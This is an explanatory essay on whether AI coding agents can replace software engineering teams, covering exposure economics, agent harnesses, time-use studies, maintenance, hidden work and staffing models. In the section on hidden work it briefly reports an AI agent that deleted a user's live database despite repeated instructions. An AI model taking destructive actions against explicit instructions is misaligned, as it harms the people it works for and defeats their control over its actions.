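# Whether AI replaces whole engineering teams or only parts of their work, and why companies misjudge what their staff do

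## What would it mean for AI to replace an engineering team?

Software engineers design, build and run computer programs, mostly in teams, because a commercial program is usually too big for one person and has to keep working for years after its first release. AI models have been able to write code since the early 2020s, and the models of 2026 can also run, test and correct it. Some companies have cut engineers because they expected AI to take over the work. Whether they are right depends partly on what the AI can do and partly on what "replace" means, since people use the word for at least three different outcomes.

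### Tasks, jobs and exposure

Economists who study automation begin by breaking jobs into tasks. A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as answering a customer's email about a late parcel. A job is the set of tasks and responsibilities that one person holds. A dentist's receptionist, for example, books appointments, takes payments, and notices when someone in the waiting room is about to faint. A team is a group of people who share responsibility for a result that none of them produces alone, such as the staff of a restaurant kitchen.

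The standard list of tasks is O\*NET, a US database that describes occupations task by task. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, the research group Epoch AI compiled a similar list of more than sixty tasks for AI research.

In the usual economic model, which del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues describe in *AI and jobs* (2025), a firm compares the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine for each task and picks the cheaper. The worker and the machine are substitutes within a task, but one task cannot substitute for another because the product needs them all. In their example of a car, welding the chassis does not make up for leaving out the brakes.

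Automation means that AI completes a piece of work without a person doing or checking it. A spam filter does this when it discards junk mail that nobody looks at. Augmentation means that a person does the work with AI and checks the result, like an accountant who lets software draft a tax return and reads it before signing. Engineers call this checking verification. If somebody still has to verify the draft, the drafting is augmentation, however good the draft is.

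Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI could help with six of an estate agent's ten tasks, the job's exposure is 60%, but the agent may well still be showing people round flats for years to come. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) describes how Eloundou and colleagues produced the best-known exposure scores. They had human annotators and GPT-4, a model from 2023, assess more than 19,000 O\*NET tasks. Their preferred measure counts a task as exposed if using GPT-4 could halve the time it takes, so a task can count even if a person still does it, only faster.

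According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), 80% of US workers hold jobs in which at least 10% of the tasks are exposed to language models. This figure describes exposure to AI and does not predict that anyone will be dismissed. The paper also describes an earlier case of the same confusion, in which some researchers rated whole occupations as high-risk. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks within those occupations, the estimated share of jobs at high risk fell to between 9% and 14% across the OECD countries.

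*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. A firm can stop after any of them. It may buy the tool and find that nobody uses it, or give tasks to the tool and keep all its staff.

### One software change, from request to operation

A hypothetical team of six engineers works on an invoicing program that small businesses pay for. A customer who has started selling to France writes in to ask for invoices that show euros as well as dollars.

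In the first stage, somebody has to find out what she means by her request. She may want a second figure at the bottom of the page, or she may want her French customers to pay in euros, which is a much larger job and involves a bank. Suppose she wants the figure.

Design comes next. The team has to choose an exchange rate supplier, decide which day's rate applies, and agree on how to handle one-cent rounding differences. It also has to make sure last year's invoices don't change when somebody reprints them.

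When outsiders think of engineers, they picture the coding stage. For this change, that might mean writing a few hundred lines, most of them in files that other people wrote years ago.

In review, a second engineer reads the new code before it is added to the product's shared code. A good reviewer asks what the invoice will show if the exchange-rate supplier is offline. Testing overlaps with review. Engineers write automated tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs and check the results, and somebody prints an invoice and looks at it.

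Release makes the change available to customers, often a small group first, with a way to undo it if it goes wrong. Here, a place for the euro amounts has to be added to the database while people are using it.

Operation comes next and lasts as long as the product does. The rate supplier may change its interface, a security hole may turn up in ready-made code the program uses, another country may join the euro, or an auditor may ask who approved the rounding rule. Maintenance is the work of keeping released software working, current and secure. An incident is a failure or security breach that staff must resolve. If the euro amounts come out blank one Sunday night, whoever is on call that week has to deal with it. Most repairs are small changes that must themselves be designed, coded, reviewed, tested and released, sometimes at three in the morning and sometimes by an engineer who never met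 the author of the code.

### How a coding agent works

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out many steps by itself, using tools. If someone asks for the cheapest train on Friday, a plain chatbot will give advice, while an agent can search the timetable, compare the fares and fill in the booking form.

A coding agent has two parts, the model and an ordinary program around it, called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how they work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a text containing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, repeating this until the model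 returns a final message. Only the harness accesses the disk, and it first checks the command against the rules the user has set. The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* describe the same division of labour.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a rival agent, uses the request "fix the failing tests" as its example. The agent runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error messages, and finds, reads and edits the relevant files. Then it runs the tests again. The tests are important here because each run gives a definite result ("2 failed, 14 passed", in the Texas slides) that the agent can use in its next step. It gets no result that clear when the question is whether the French customers can understand the new invoice.

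Two limits follow from the design. First, the model can take in only so much text at once, so in a long session the harness replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. Second, only some mistakes are easy to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit by pressing a key twice, but it cannot do the same for databases or live software. In the invoicing example, a mistake during the release may therefore damage customers' records, rather than just waste some time as a coding mistake would.

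The same agent can automate work or augment a person's work, depending on how much the user lets it do without asking. In Claude Code's manual mode, a person approves every file edit and command. In its automatic mode, a second AI system screens most actions and blocks the risky ones. Usually a person still checks the result. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent adds a "like" button to a website and runs the tests, and then the user checks the work.

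By late 2026 such agents could work for long periods. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest generally available model, describes the model working on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinating hundreds of subagents (agents that each take on one part of the job), sometimes more than a thousand. *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026) recounts a demonstration in which Anthropic's engineers asked for a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the agents wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days without a break. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. The same article reports that Claude makes more than 90% of the changes to Anthropic's core code.

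Other work went less smoothly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and graded the output as they would a colleague's. The best models met about two thirds of the requirements. Hong and colleagues don't consider this two thirds of the way to automation, because they would have rejected each of those pieces of work or sent it back, and a person still had to find and fix the mistakes. For one task, making a basic chart, a model now produces acceptable work on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the newer models tested met the standard for employees.

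### No engineers, fewer engineers, or different work

Someone who predicts that AI will replace engineering teams may mean that companies will need no engineers, that they will need fewer, or that the same engineers will do different work. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

"No engineers" is the most demanding meaning of replacement, because it requires AI to handle every stage from request to operation with no engineer doing or checking any of the work. The evidence would be a product with paying customers that ran for several years, through incidents, security repairs and at least one difficult audit, without an engineer on the payroll or on contract. One well-documented case would show that this is possible, though not that it is common. The operating system does not qualify. It is impressive evidence about coding, testing and review, but it is a prototype built in eight days,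 so it provides little evidence about long-term operation.

A company may need fewer engineers even if AI never takes over a whole job. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) finds that AI more often automates selected tasks than entire occupations, but adds that a job can still disappear when the remaining tasks are too few or too irregular to sustain it. If agents took over coding and testing for the invoicing program, the remaining work might occupy four engineers instead of six. The order of the tasks also matters. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) discusses research in which AI takes over unbroken chains of steps and firms regroup the remaining steps into new jobs. Coding and testing are consecutive steps, so an agent can do both without stopping, but the chain breaks if the company requires a person to read the code in between.

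To support this claim, a study would have to show that a team produced the same product at the same quality with fewer paid engineering hours. It would have to count everyone's hours, including contractors', and run long enough for bad code to cause problems. A comparison with similar teams that did not use AI would help a great deal.

Even a solid result of that kind would not settle how many engineers a company employs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that higher productivity lowers prices, and that employment can grow if customers then buy much more. Something similar can happen inside a firm. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped engineers finish software migrations (moves of a working system from one technology to another) that had been infeasible before, so the models were not replacing work that engineers already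 did.

"Different work" means that the engineers stay but their mix of tasks changes. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) draws on recent theory in which AI can split and regroup jobs even when it fully automates no task, because it also changes how hard it is to coordinate people and pass knowledge between them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues mention the older precedent of bank tellers, who moved from handling cash to serving customers. The right evidence is a record of how engineers spent their hours before and after adopting AI.

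New job descriptions are much weaker evidence. In a simulation in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), an AI model rewrote thousands of public-sector roles, replacing tasks that AI could take over. Nearly two thirds of the new tasks involved reviewing, validating or checking AI output. The study's design could not show whether these tasks would really change what people do or only keep a human in the loop on paper.

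Anthropic's 90% figure is the share of the company's code changes that AI writes. It could be true whether Anthropic needs fewer engineers for each product or its engineers now spend the day on design and review. It is weak evidence that a company can do without engineers, since Anthropic's announcements keep mentioning its engineers.

### What a job cut does and does not show

An AI-attributed cut is a job cut for which the employer gives AI as the reason, whether or not AI took over the work. Suppose the invoicing company dismisses two of its six engineers and cites AI. An outsider knows for certain only that two people have left. AI may now be doing their work, but four other things can happen to it.

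The company may have dropped the work. Perhaps the two engineers kept the program's ready-made components up to date, and now nobody does. Customers will notice nothing for months. Or the work may have passed to the four remaining engineers, who are now each on call one week in four instead of one week in six. The company may also have sent the work to contractors, which moves the cost from the payroll to a supplier's bill. Sometimes nobody needs the work any more because the company has stopped selling the product those two looked after, and their jobs would have gone even without AI.

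Real cuts probably mix several of these. To find out which, a company can go through the tasks one at a time and check who does each of them now. Most firms have the records for this, such as on-call rotas, suppliers' invoices and the list of products still on sale. Outsiders rarely see them, so the headcounts that the payments company Block and Facebook's owner Meta announced cannot by themselves show what AI took over there. The timing of the check also matters, because neglected maintenance takes a while to cause an incident. A company that looks three months after a cut will tend to conclude that AI has covered everything.

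Rehiring is similarly ambiguous. A company that brings back one of its two engineers may have automated much of the work and cut one person too many.

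## What do engineers do besides write code?

Coding was one of seven stages that the euro invoice went through. Most research estimates of the time engineers spend coding fall between a tenth and a third of their week.

### Where the working week goes

The best-known study of how developers spend their time, *Today was a Good Day* by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, predates AI coding tools. It is based on 5,971 responses from developers at Microsoft. On a typical day, they reported spending 17% of their working time coding, 15% in meetings, 14% fixing bugs, 10% on email, 8% testing and 5% reviewing colleagues' code. Thomas Zimmermann, one of the researchers, said in a 2019 interview with Microsoft Research that developers coded for 96 minutes on a good day and 66 on a bad one.

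People are poor at remembering how they spent their time, so recorded data is useful. For *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues installed monitoring software on the computers of 20 developers at four companies, for an average of 11 workdays each. The average day lasted 8.4 hours, and developers were active at the computer for 4.3 of them. They spent about a quarter of the whole day on coding and closely related work. Time spent on email ranged from under a minute a day at one company to more than an hour at another. The *Global Code Time Report*, which uses data from code editors, reports a median of 55 minutes of coding on Wednesdays, the busiest day, which is slightly less than Zimmermann's figure for a bad day.

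Later surveys cover more kinds of employer. In *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021) asked engineers working from home around the world about the 15 activities on Microsoft's list. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed engineers at Microsoft again, using a list of 16 activities. Atlassian, which sells software for organising team projects, surveys developers every year. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) studied a small group of developers at the German software company SAP.

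| Study | Sample | Method | Share of time spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues, monitoring | 20 developers, four companies | Software on their computers | About 25%, including related work |
| Meyer and colleagues, survey | 5,971 responses, Microsoft | Reports on a workday | 17% |
| Russo and colleagues | 192 engineers, spring 2020 | Reports on the past week, twice | 18% and 20% |
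| Kumar and colleagues | 484 Microsoft developers, mid-2024 | Hours in the last five workdays | About 11% |
| Atlassian | 3,500 people, six countries, 2025 | Survey | 16% |
| Brandebusemeyer and colleagues | 21 SAP developers | Estimates of a regular week | 29% |

Much of the variation in estimates of how long engineers spend coding comes from how studies define it. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) compares these studies and finds that coding takes 11% to 16% of the week when researchers split the week into many narrow activities, but over 60% when they count related work such as debugging as coding. Microsoft now uses estimates of about 15% for writing new code and 25% to 30% for writing, testing and debugging code.

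The figures also depend on who answered and when. Only 8% of the developers Kumar and colleagues invited completed the survey, and they did so during a company-wide security drive. *The AI-Native Developer*, which apparently draws on the same answers, gives 14% for coding and 11% for security and compliance. Its coding figure may differ from theirs only because one is a median and the other an average.

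Some of the time engineers spend not coding is probably wasted. Half of Atlassian's respondents said they lost ten or more hours a week, largely to organisational problems such as hunting for information. But when Kumar and colleagues asked developers to describe their ideal week, the developers gave only about 20% of it to coding. Wilson (2021) reports in *The Daily Life of Software Developers* that Microsoft's developers disliked meetings mainly while they were building something, and found them useful during planning and release.

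Time-use data since agents spread are thinner, because the newer surveys mostly measure how much code AI writes. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they said agents wrote about 47% of their code outright, and one in five said they wrote no code without AI. A developer whose agent writes half the code may still spend half of their former coding time instructing and correcting the agent.

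For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed engineers who used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Of the participants, 82% said they spent less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it, which replaced some of the coding. They recruited largely through their own professional networks and asked only whether people felt they spent more or less time, so the study gives the direction of the change but not its size.

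In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), based on 1,149 responses from October 2025, developers still spent about 24% of their week on toil, meaning work that frustrates them or slows them down. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, says part of that toil had shifted to correcting and rewriting AI code. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers Atlassian's latest survey, in which only 26% of developers reported that AI saved them at least ten hours a week, down from 68% a year earlier. The savings may have shrunk, or developers may have forgotten how long tasks took before AI.

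AI can help with more than 15% of the job, because agents also debug, write tests and draft documents. But the time-use studies help explain how AI can write most of Anthropic's code while the company still employs engineers.

### How much of the cost is maintenance?

Nearly every argument about replacing engineers includes a second number, that maintenance makes up 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost. Siddiqi (2026), in *The system around the code*, for example, cites the software engineer Robert Glass for a range of 40% to 80%. Glass published his figures in 2002 and relied on much older work by the management researchers Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson.

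In 1978 Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins published a survey of corporate computing departments, with answers from 69 of the 120 organisations they contacted. As background, they cited rough estimates that maintenance took as much as 75% to 80% of the work, but their respondents reported spending about half of their staff time on it. Lientz and Swanson then surveyed 487 organisations for a book published in 1980 and again found that the share was about half.

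The famous range is higher than the figures in its usual source, which are shares of staff hours in a given year, not of lifetime cost. Those figures were also managers' estimates, from an era when companies mostly wrote their own payroll and accounting programs.

The bigger problem is that the 1978 survey defined "maintenance" broadly. About 60% of it was improvements, largely new features that users had asked for. Another 18% was adapting programs to changes around them, such as a new computer, and only 17% was fixing errors. By that definition the euro invoice is maintenance, though most engineers today would call it development. Fixing and adapting alone took less than a fifth of staff time.

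The managers' 1978 estimate of the share of work spent fixing errors may be too low. In 2003 the software researcher Stephen Schach and colleagues checked the split against the recorded changes to three programs, including the core of the Linux operating system, and found that error fixing made up more than three times the share the managers had estimated.

Lifetime cost also depends on how long the program stays in use. An app that its maker abandons after a year has almost no maintenance cost, while a bank's thirty-year-old ledger has had few other costs for decades. For a product with paying customers, it is reasonable to expect half or more of the engineering effort to come after the first release, but the share isn't fixed at 60% to 80%. Much of that later work is ordinary coding on an existing program, so not all of it is beyond AI.

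### Work that leaves little trace

Engineers track planned work in tickets, which are entries in a shared to-do list. Hidden work is necessary work that tickets, job descriptions and performance measures leave out, and the invoicing team does a lot of it.

Its program contains a lot of code that other people wrote, such as the code that draws the invoice as a PDF or encrypts passwords. The makers of those components release new versions and eventually stop fixing the old ones, so somebody has to install the new versions and find out what they break. A team that skips this for three years may face several incompatible upgrades at once, a typical case of technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes slower or riskier).

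Engineers also have to keep access rights up to date. When a support employee leaves, somebody must remove her access to customers' records, and programs have their own passwords and keys, which expire. Siddiqi describes how an AI agent deleted the live database of the software investor Jason Lemkin in July 2025, despite repeated instructions. The remedy was to separate the development system from the live one, so that nobody working on the first could reach the second. An engineer doing routine access management would have separated them on the first day, without anyone noticing the work.

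Similarly, a team has to restore a backup to learn whether it works. In a recovery drill, an engineer rebuilds the database on an empty machine from last night's copy and times the process. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores other firms' code, deleted the live database by mistake. Staff then discovered that none of their five backup and copying methods was working reliably. They recovered most of the data because someone happened to have made a copy about six hours earlier.

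On-call duty is easier to quantify. Customers use the invoicing program at weekends, so somebody has to be reachable all 168 hours of the week. With six engineers, each is on call for eight or nine weeks a year. With four, each is on call for thirteen weeks, and with three, more than seventeen, before anyone takes a holiday. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a software industry newsletter, that a healthy rota needs six or more engineers if someone is to take every alert seriously. He adds that in a team of three to five, one holiday, one illness and one urgent appointment can leave two people doing everything.

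*Site Reliability Engineering*, Google's 2016 handbook, gives a similar number. Google keeps two people on call at a time, and nobody should spend more than a quarter of their time on call, so a team in one office needs at least eight people. If two offices in distant time zones split the day, each needs six. These are rules of thumb, and some small companies put their engineers on call more often. But the minimum depends on the hours in a week and people's need for sleep, so it stays the same even if AI doubles the speed of coding. It would fall if AI could resolve most alerts without waking anyone, or if several small teams shared a rota, though the person on call might then never have seen the program that failed.

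Engineers also collect evidence for auditors. An auditor may ask for proof that the engineer who wrote a rounding rule did not also approve it, a list of everyone with access to customer data, and a report on the last recovery drill. Some laws and standards require such checks. Collecting the evidence takes days unless someone has been filing it all year.

Retiring an old system involves more than switching it off. Before the team removes the old export function, somebody has to find out who still uses it, even if that is only one accountant who needs it every April. The team also has to find somewhere to put the data, and tax rules may require customers to keep old invoices for years.

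Engineers also teach newcomers and work out what vague requests mean, both mostly by talking. Developers surveyed by Kumar and colleagues said mentoring was among the activities they spent the least time on, and they wanted to spend more. Without a conversation to clarify the request, the customer who wanted a euro figure at the bottom of the page might have got an entire payment system. Sometimes the best result of such a conversation is a decision not to write any code.

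Surveys can easily miss work like this. Kumar and colleagues based their list of 16 activities on interviews with 12 developers. The list includes technical presentations but not upgrades, access rights, backups or retiring old systems. Respondents must have counted those hours under something else, perhaps "security and compliance", or left them out.

### One flaw, from announcement to record

On Thursday 9 December 2021, news spread of a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs used to log their activity. If an attacker could get a certain line of text into the log, the program might fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it. Suppose the invoicing program used Log4j.

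When a security flaw is found in Log4j, a logging library, an engineer has to notice, either by following security announcements or by reading warnings from an automatic scanner. She then has to work out whether the team's program contains Log4j. The team's list of components may not mention it, because it can be included in another component, such as the one that makes the PDFs.

Next she judges how serious the flaw is. The program logs the name of every new customer, and anyone on the internet can type a name into the sign-up form, so an attacker can reach the flaw. Many customers send their invoices on Fridays, so taking the service offline tonight would lose business. Someone with the authority to decide must weigh that loss against a possible theft of everyone's records.

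The patch may change only one line, the version number of Log4j. If the flawed version is inside the PDF component, the team must either wait for the component's maker to update it or force the component to use the newer version and hope that the two work together.

Next, the team runs the automated tests, which take minutes, and somebody prints an invoice and checks that the log still works. The team would usually release to a small group first, but this time that would leave all the other customers exposed in the meantime, so it may skip that step. A second engineer reads the change and stays up to watch the release.

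After the team fixes the flaw, an engineer still has to search the old logs for text the attack leaves behind, to find out whether anyone got in before the fix. Finally, somebody writes down when the team learned of the flaw, what it decided, who approved the release and what the search found, so that the team can answer customers on Monday and the auditor in the spring.

The first fix for Log4j was incomplete. A second followed within days, and then a third, because attackers could still crash programs that used the second. The team went through the whole process three times before Christmas.

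A coding agent in 2026 could do much of this quickly, including finding the component, making the edit, testing it and drafting the record. The decisions about Friday's invoices and the skipped precaution take a few minutes each and depend on knowing the customers. An outsider looking at the code afterwards would see three changes to a version number.

### Glue work

Some hidden work involves people rather than technical systems. In her 2019 talk *Being Glue*, the software engineer Tanya Reilly used the term "glue work" for tasks such as noticing that two teams are building incompatible things, asking the awkward question about a design, helping a stuck colleague, and making sure a newcomer has someone to talk to. This work often decides whether a project succeeds, but the engineer in Reilly's story, who does a great deal of it, fails to get promoted because her managers don't think she is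 technical enough.

Reilly advised junior engineers doing glue work to do less of it and write more code, because code gets people promoted. She was writing about careers and offered no measurements, but her argument also bears on job cuts. A company that ranks its engineers by code output will place the glue person near the bottom. After she leaves, each remaining engineer's output will look the same as before, at least until two halves of a project fail to fit together.

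AI could surely do parts of this work. An agent that reads every team's design documents might spot the incompatibility sooner than Reilly's engineer would. But getting two team leads to give way depends on their trusting whoever asks.

### What the makers know

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave the classic account of why a program needs the people who work on it. In "Programming as Theory Building" (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up while they work, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has the theory of a thing, in this sense, can handle it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

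Naur named three abilities that a programmer with the theory of a program has and that documents cannot fully supply. She can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, and why each piece of it is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, she can also see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs.

Naur's main evidence was a case he knew. One group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. A second group wanted to extend it, and received the full code, extensive documentation and personal advice. Even so, several of the extensions they proposed ignored facilities the design already offered and added patches that would have ruined its simplicity. The first group saw this at once and found simple solutions within the existing design. Years later, after other programmers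 had taken over without such guidance, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running, and that nobody can revive it from the documents alone.

One case, told by a participant, is thin evidence for such a strong claim. The claim is also easier to challenge in 2026, because an AI agent can read all the code, every past change with its author's note, every ticket and every archived chat, which no human newcomer has ever done. Naur also thought that a theory could not be reduced to rules, which was a serious objection to the AI of 1985. That objection has lost much of its force because today's models learn from examples and don't apply a written list of rules.

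An agent can recover the reasons behind code only as far as someone recorded them. Suppose an invoicing program always adds a leftover cent to the last line of the invoice. If the note on that change mentions that a French accounting package rejects anything else, an agent will find it faster than a person would. If the engineer learned this from a customer by phone and wrote nothing down, the agent sees an unexplained rule and may remove it. A human successor would be in the same position. This half of Naur's argument is therefore a reason not to dismiss the engineers who were there, whether a person or an agent replaces them.

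A company can document only part of what its engineers know, because some of it is tacit knowledge, meaning things they can do but have not put into words and often could not. For example, an experienced engineer looks at a graph of server activity and senses that something is wrong before she can say what. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularized the idea, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell".

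Naur's third ability, making changes that fit, is the easiest to test. Siddiqi cites a 2026 paper in which agents succeeded on more than 80% of isolated tasks but on at most 38% once the software had to keep evolving. Naur would have predicted this gap, but a new generation of models could close it, and the result doesn't show whether the agents lacked a theory of the software or were just worse at long jobs.

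*Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) argues that an AI can't be held accountable, however much it understands, because nobody can fine or imprison it, and that people can't be responsible for what they don't understand. The second claim is too strong, since a hospital director answers for operations she could not perform. But she relies on surgeons who do understand them, and a firm that sells payment software will likewise want somebody who understands the software.

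The engineers who remain may be losing some of that understanding. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 239 developers who ranked eight review activities by how much time they took. For changes written by AI, running the code moved up the ranking, while understanding the purpose of the change and writing feedback moved down. The ranking does not show how many hours each activity took, and running the code is a sensible way to check it. But review is also how a second engineer learns why the program is written the way it is.

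The operating system that Anthropic's agents wrote in eight days would make a good test of Naur's claim that a program's theory has to be in people's heads, since no person wrote its code. Naur was wrong if agents can keep changing it for ten years without their patches obscuring its design.

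## Why can AI do most of the tasks and still not replace most of the staff?

If AI can do 70% of an engineering team's work, the team doesn't necessarily need 70% fewer engineers, though its manager may expect that. Staffing also depends on checking, on-call duty, customers and the order of the work, and one of these can even increase the number of staff needed.

### Ten engineers and 70% of the work

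Suppose the company behind the invoicing program has grown and now employs ten engineers, who spend 70% of their time on work that AI can do. Somebody has to check what the AI produces, and this takes 10% of the time that the whole team used to work. If *s* is the share of time that AI takes over and *c* is the cost of checking, then each unit of output needs this fraction of the old labour:

$$L = 1 - s + c = 1 - 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.4$$

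If customers want exactly as much software as before, four engineers can do the work of ten. AI does 70% of the work, but the team shrinks by only 60% because checking AI's output takes the time of one engineer. Even if AI did every task, one engineer in ten would have to stay as long as the checking still took as much time.

The on-call rota still takes about six engineers, so the company keeps six, although it needs only four for everything else. Each unit of software now takes 40% of the labour it used to, so if the other two also build software, the six can produce 50% more than the original ten did.

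The 70% in this example is a share of working time. Managers more often know the share of cases AI handles, which can badly mislead them. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, points out that a success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases cost more than the average one. Suppose AI closes 70% of support tickets, but those were the easy ones, which took only 45% of the engineers' time. Then *L* is 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65, and the company needs six or seven people instead of four. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants, where designers automated the tasks that were easy to automate and left the rest to the operators.

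### When a lower price brings in more customers

The example so far assumes that customers want a fixed amount of software, but they may buy more if the company passes its savings on through lower prices. The price elasticity of demand measures this response. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% price cut raises sales by about 5%, and with an elasticity of 1.5 it raises them by about 15%.

Suppose the price falls in step with labour cost, to 0.4 of what it was. With an elasticity of ε, sales grow to 0.4 to the power of −ε, and the number of engineers becomes

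$$N = 10 \times L \times L^{-\varepsilon} = 10 \times 0.4^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

| Elasticity | Software sold (before = 1) | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 15.8 |

The same AI, doing the same 70% of the work, can therefore shrink the team to four or increase it to almost sixteen, depending on whether the elasticity of demand is below or above 1. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives a starker example. Ten workers who each made one calculator a day become able to make ten each. If people want no more calculators than before, the firm dismisses nine of the workers.

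The last row of the table is optimistic because it assumes that engineers' wages make up the whole price. If half of the price covers servers, sales staff and tax, the price falls only to 0.7 of its original level, and with an elasticity of 1.5 the company needs 6.8 engineers, not 15.8. To keep all ten, it would need an elasticity of about 2.6. If it has few competitors, it may not lower its price at all, in which case it again needs only four engineers.

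Many engineers work on software that nobody buys, such as a bank's internal systems. The managers who ask for projects take the place of customers, and unmet demand depends on how many projects they turned down because of the cost. Most large firms have a long list of such projects, but that doesn't prove demand is high, since some are on the list because nobody wanted them very much.

### One bad step

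Adding up the shares of time spent on tasks AI can do is a good way to estimate how much of a job it can replace only if the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. Imas gives the example of a drummer, who can be on the beat most of the time and still not be much use.

The economist Michael Kremer built this idea into a model in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In an O-ring model, the value of a product depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, so one step with near-zero quality makes the whole product nearly worthless. Reliability multiplies in the same way. If a piece of work has 20 steps, failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that it comes out right is the success rate per step to the power of 20.

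| Success rate per step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If an AI has a 95% chance of getting each step right, almost two out of three products that take 20 steps will contain a fault. To get 95% of those products right, it would need to get about 99.7% of the steps right. Real agents do better than this calculation suggests when a test exposes a mistake, because they can try again.

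Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's model to a single worker's job, and get a more cheerful result for the worker. Suppose the job has *n* equally important tasks and she divides her *h* hours evenly among them. If the quality of each task is *a* times the hours she spends on it, her output is the product of the *n* qualities. Then the firm automates *k* of the tasks with a machine that works at quality θ, and she spreads the same hours over what is left:

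$$\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{n} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, she can give more attention to the rest, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. If seven of her ten tasks are automated, each remaining task gets more than three times as much attention. Output then rises even if the machine does its seven tasks only about 60% as well as she did. Labour income can rise too, because the value of the rest of the work depends on the tasks she still does. Gans and Goldfarb therefore conclude that exposure scores, which add tasks up, overstate how many people will lose their jobs.

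The effect in this version is too large to believe. If the machine only matched her old quality, the formula would give 37 times the old output, because it lets quality grow in proportion to time without limit. An engineer who spends three times as long on a design seldom makes it three times as good. Some field evidence does suggest that focus raises output, though. In *Automation Enables Specialization*, researchers rotated supermarket cashiers between their usual job of scanning goods and taking payment and one without the payment task. The cashiers scanned over 10% faster when they didn't have to take payment. That gain is far smaller than the formula would give, and it comes from work where speed matters more than judgement.

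Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, seemed to have something similar in mind in May 2026, when he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, accepts this as one possible outcome. Lawyers relieved of document review might give better advice and attract more clients. There might also be less legal work to do, and fewer lawyers needed to do it, so the outcome again depends on elasticity. Higher wages don't imply more jobs either. In an example Gans takes from the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, software removes the routine bookkeeping from an accounting clerk's job. The remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so pay can rise while employment falls.

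The focus mechanism suggests that the engineers on the team of ten could spend the freed time on recovery drills, design and conversations with customers instead of being dismissed. Whether the company pays them to do so depends on whether customers notice the difference.

### Why the order of the steps matters

The 10% figure for checking in the ten-person example assumes a certain number of checks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds its model around that number. In the model, a firm's work is a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person checks the result. AI can also do several adjacent steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, and a person then checks only the last one. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI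 does the middle three steps, she checks only the report.

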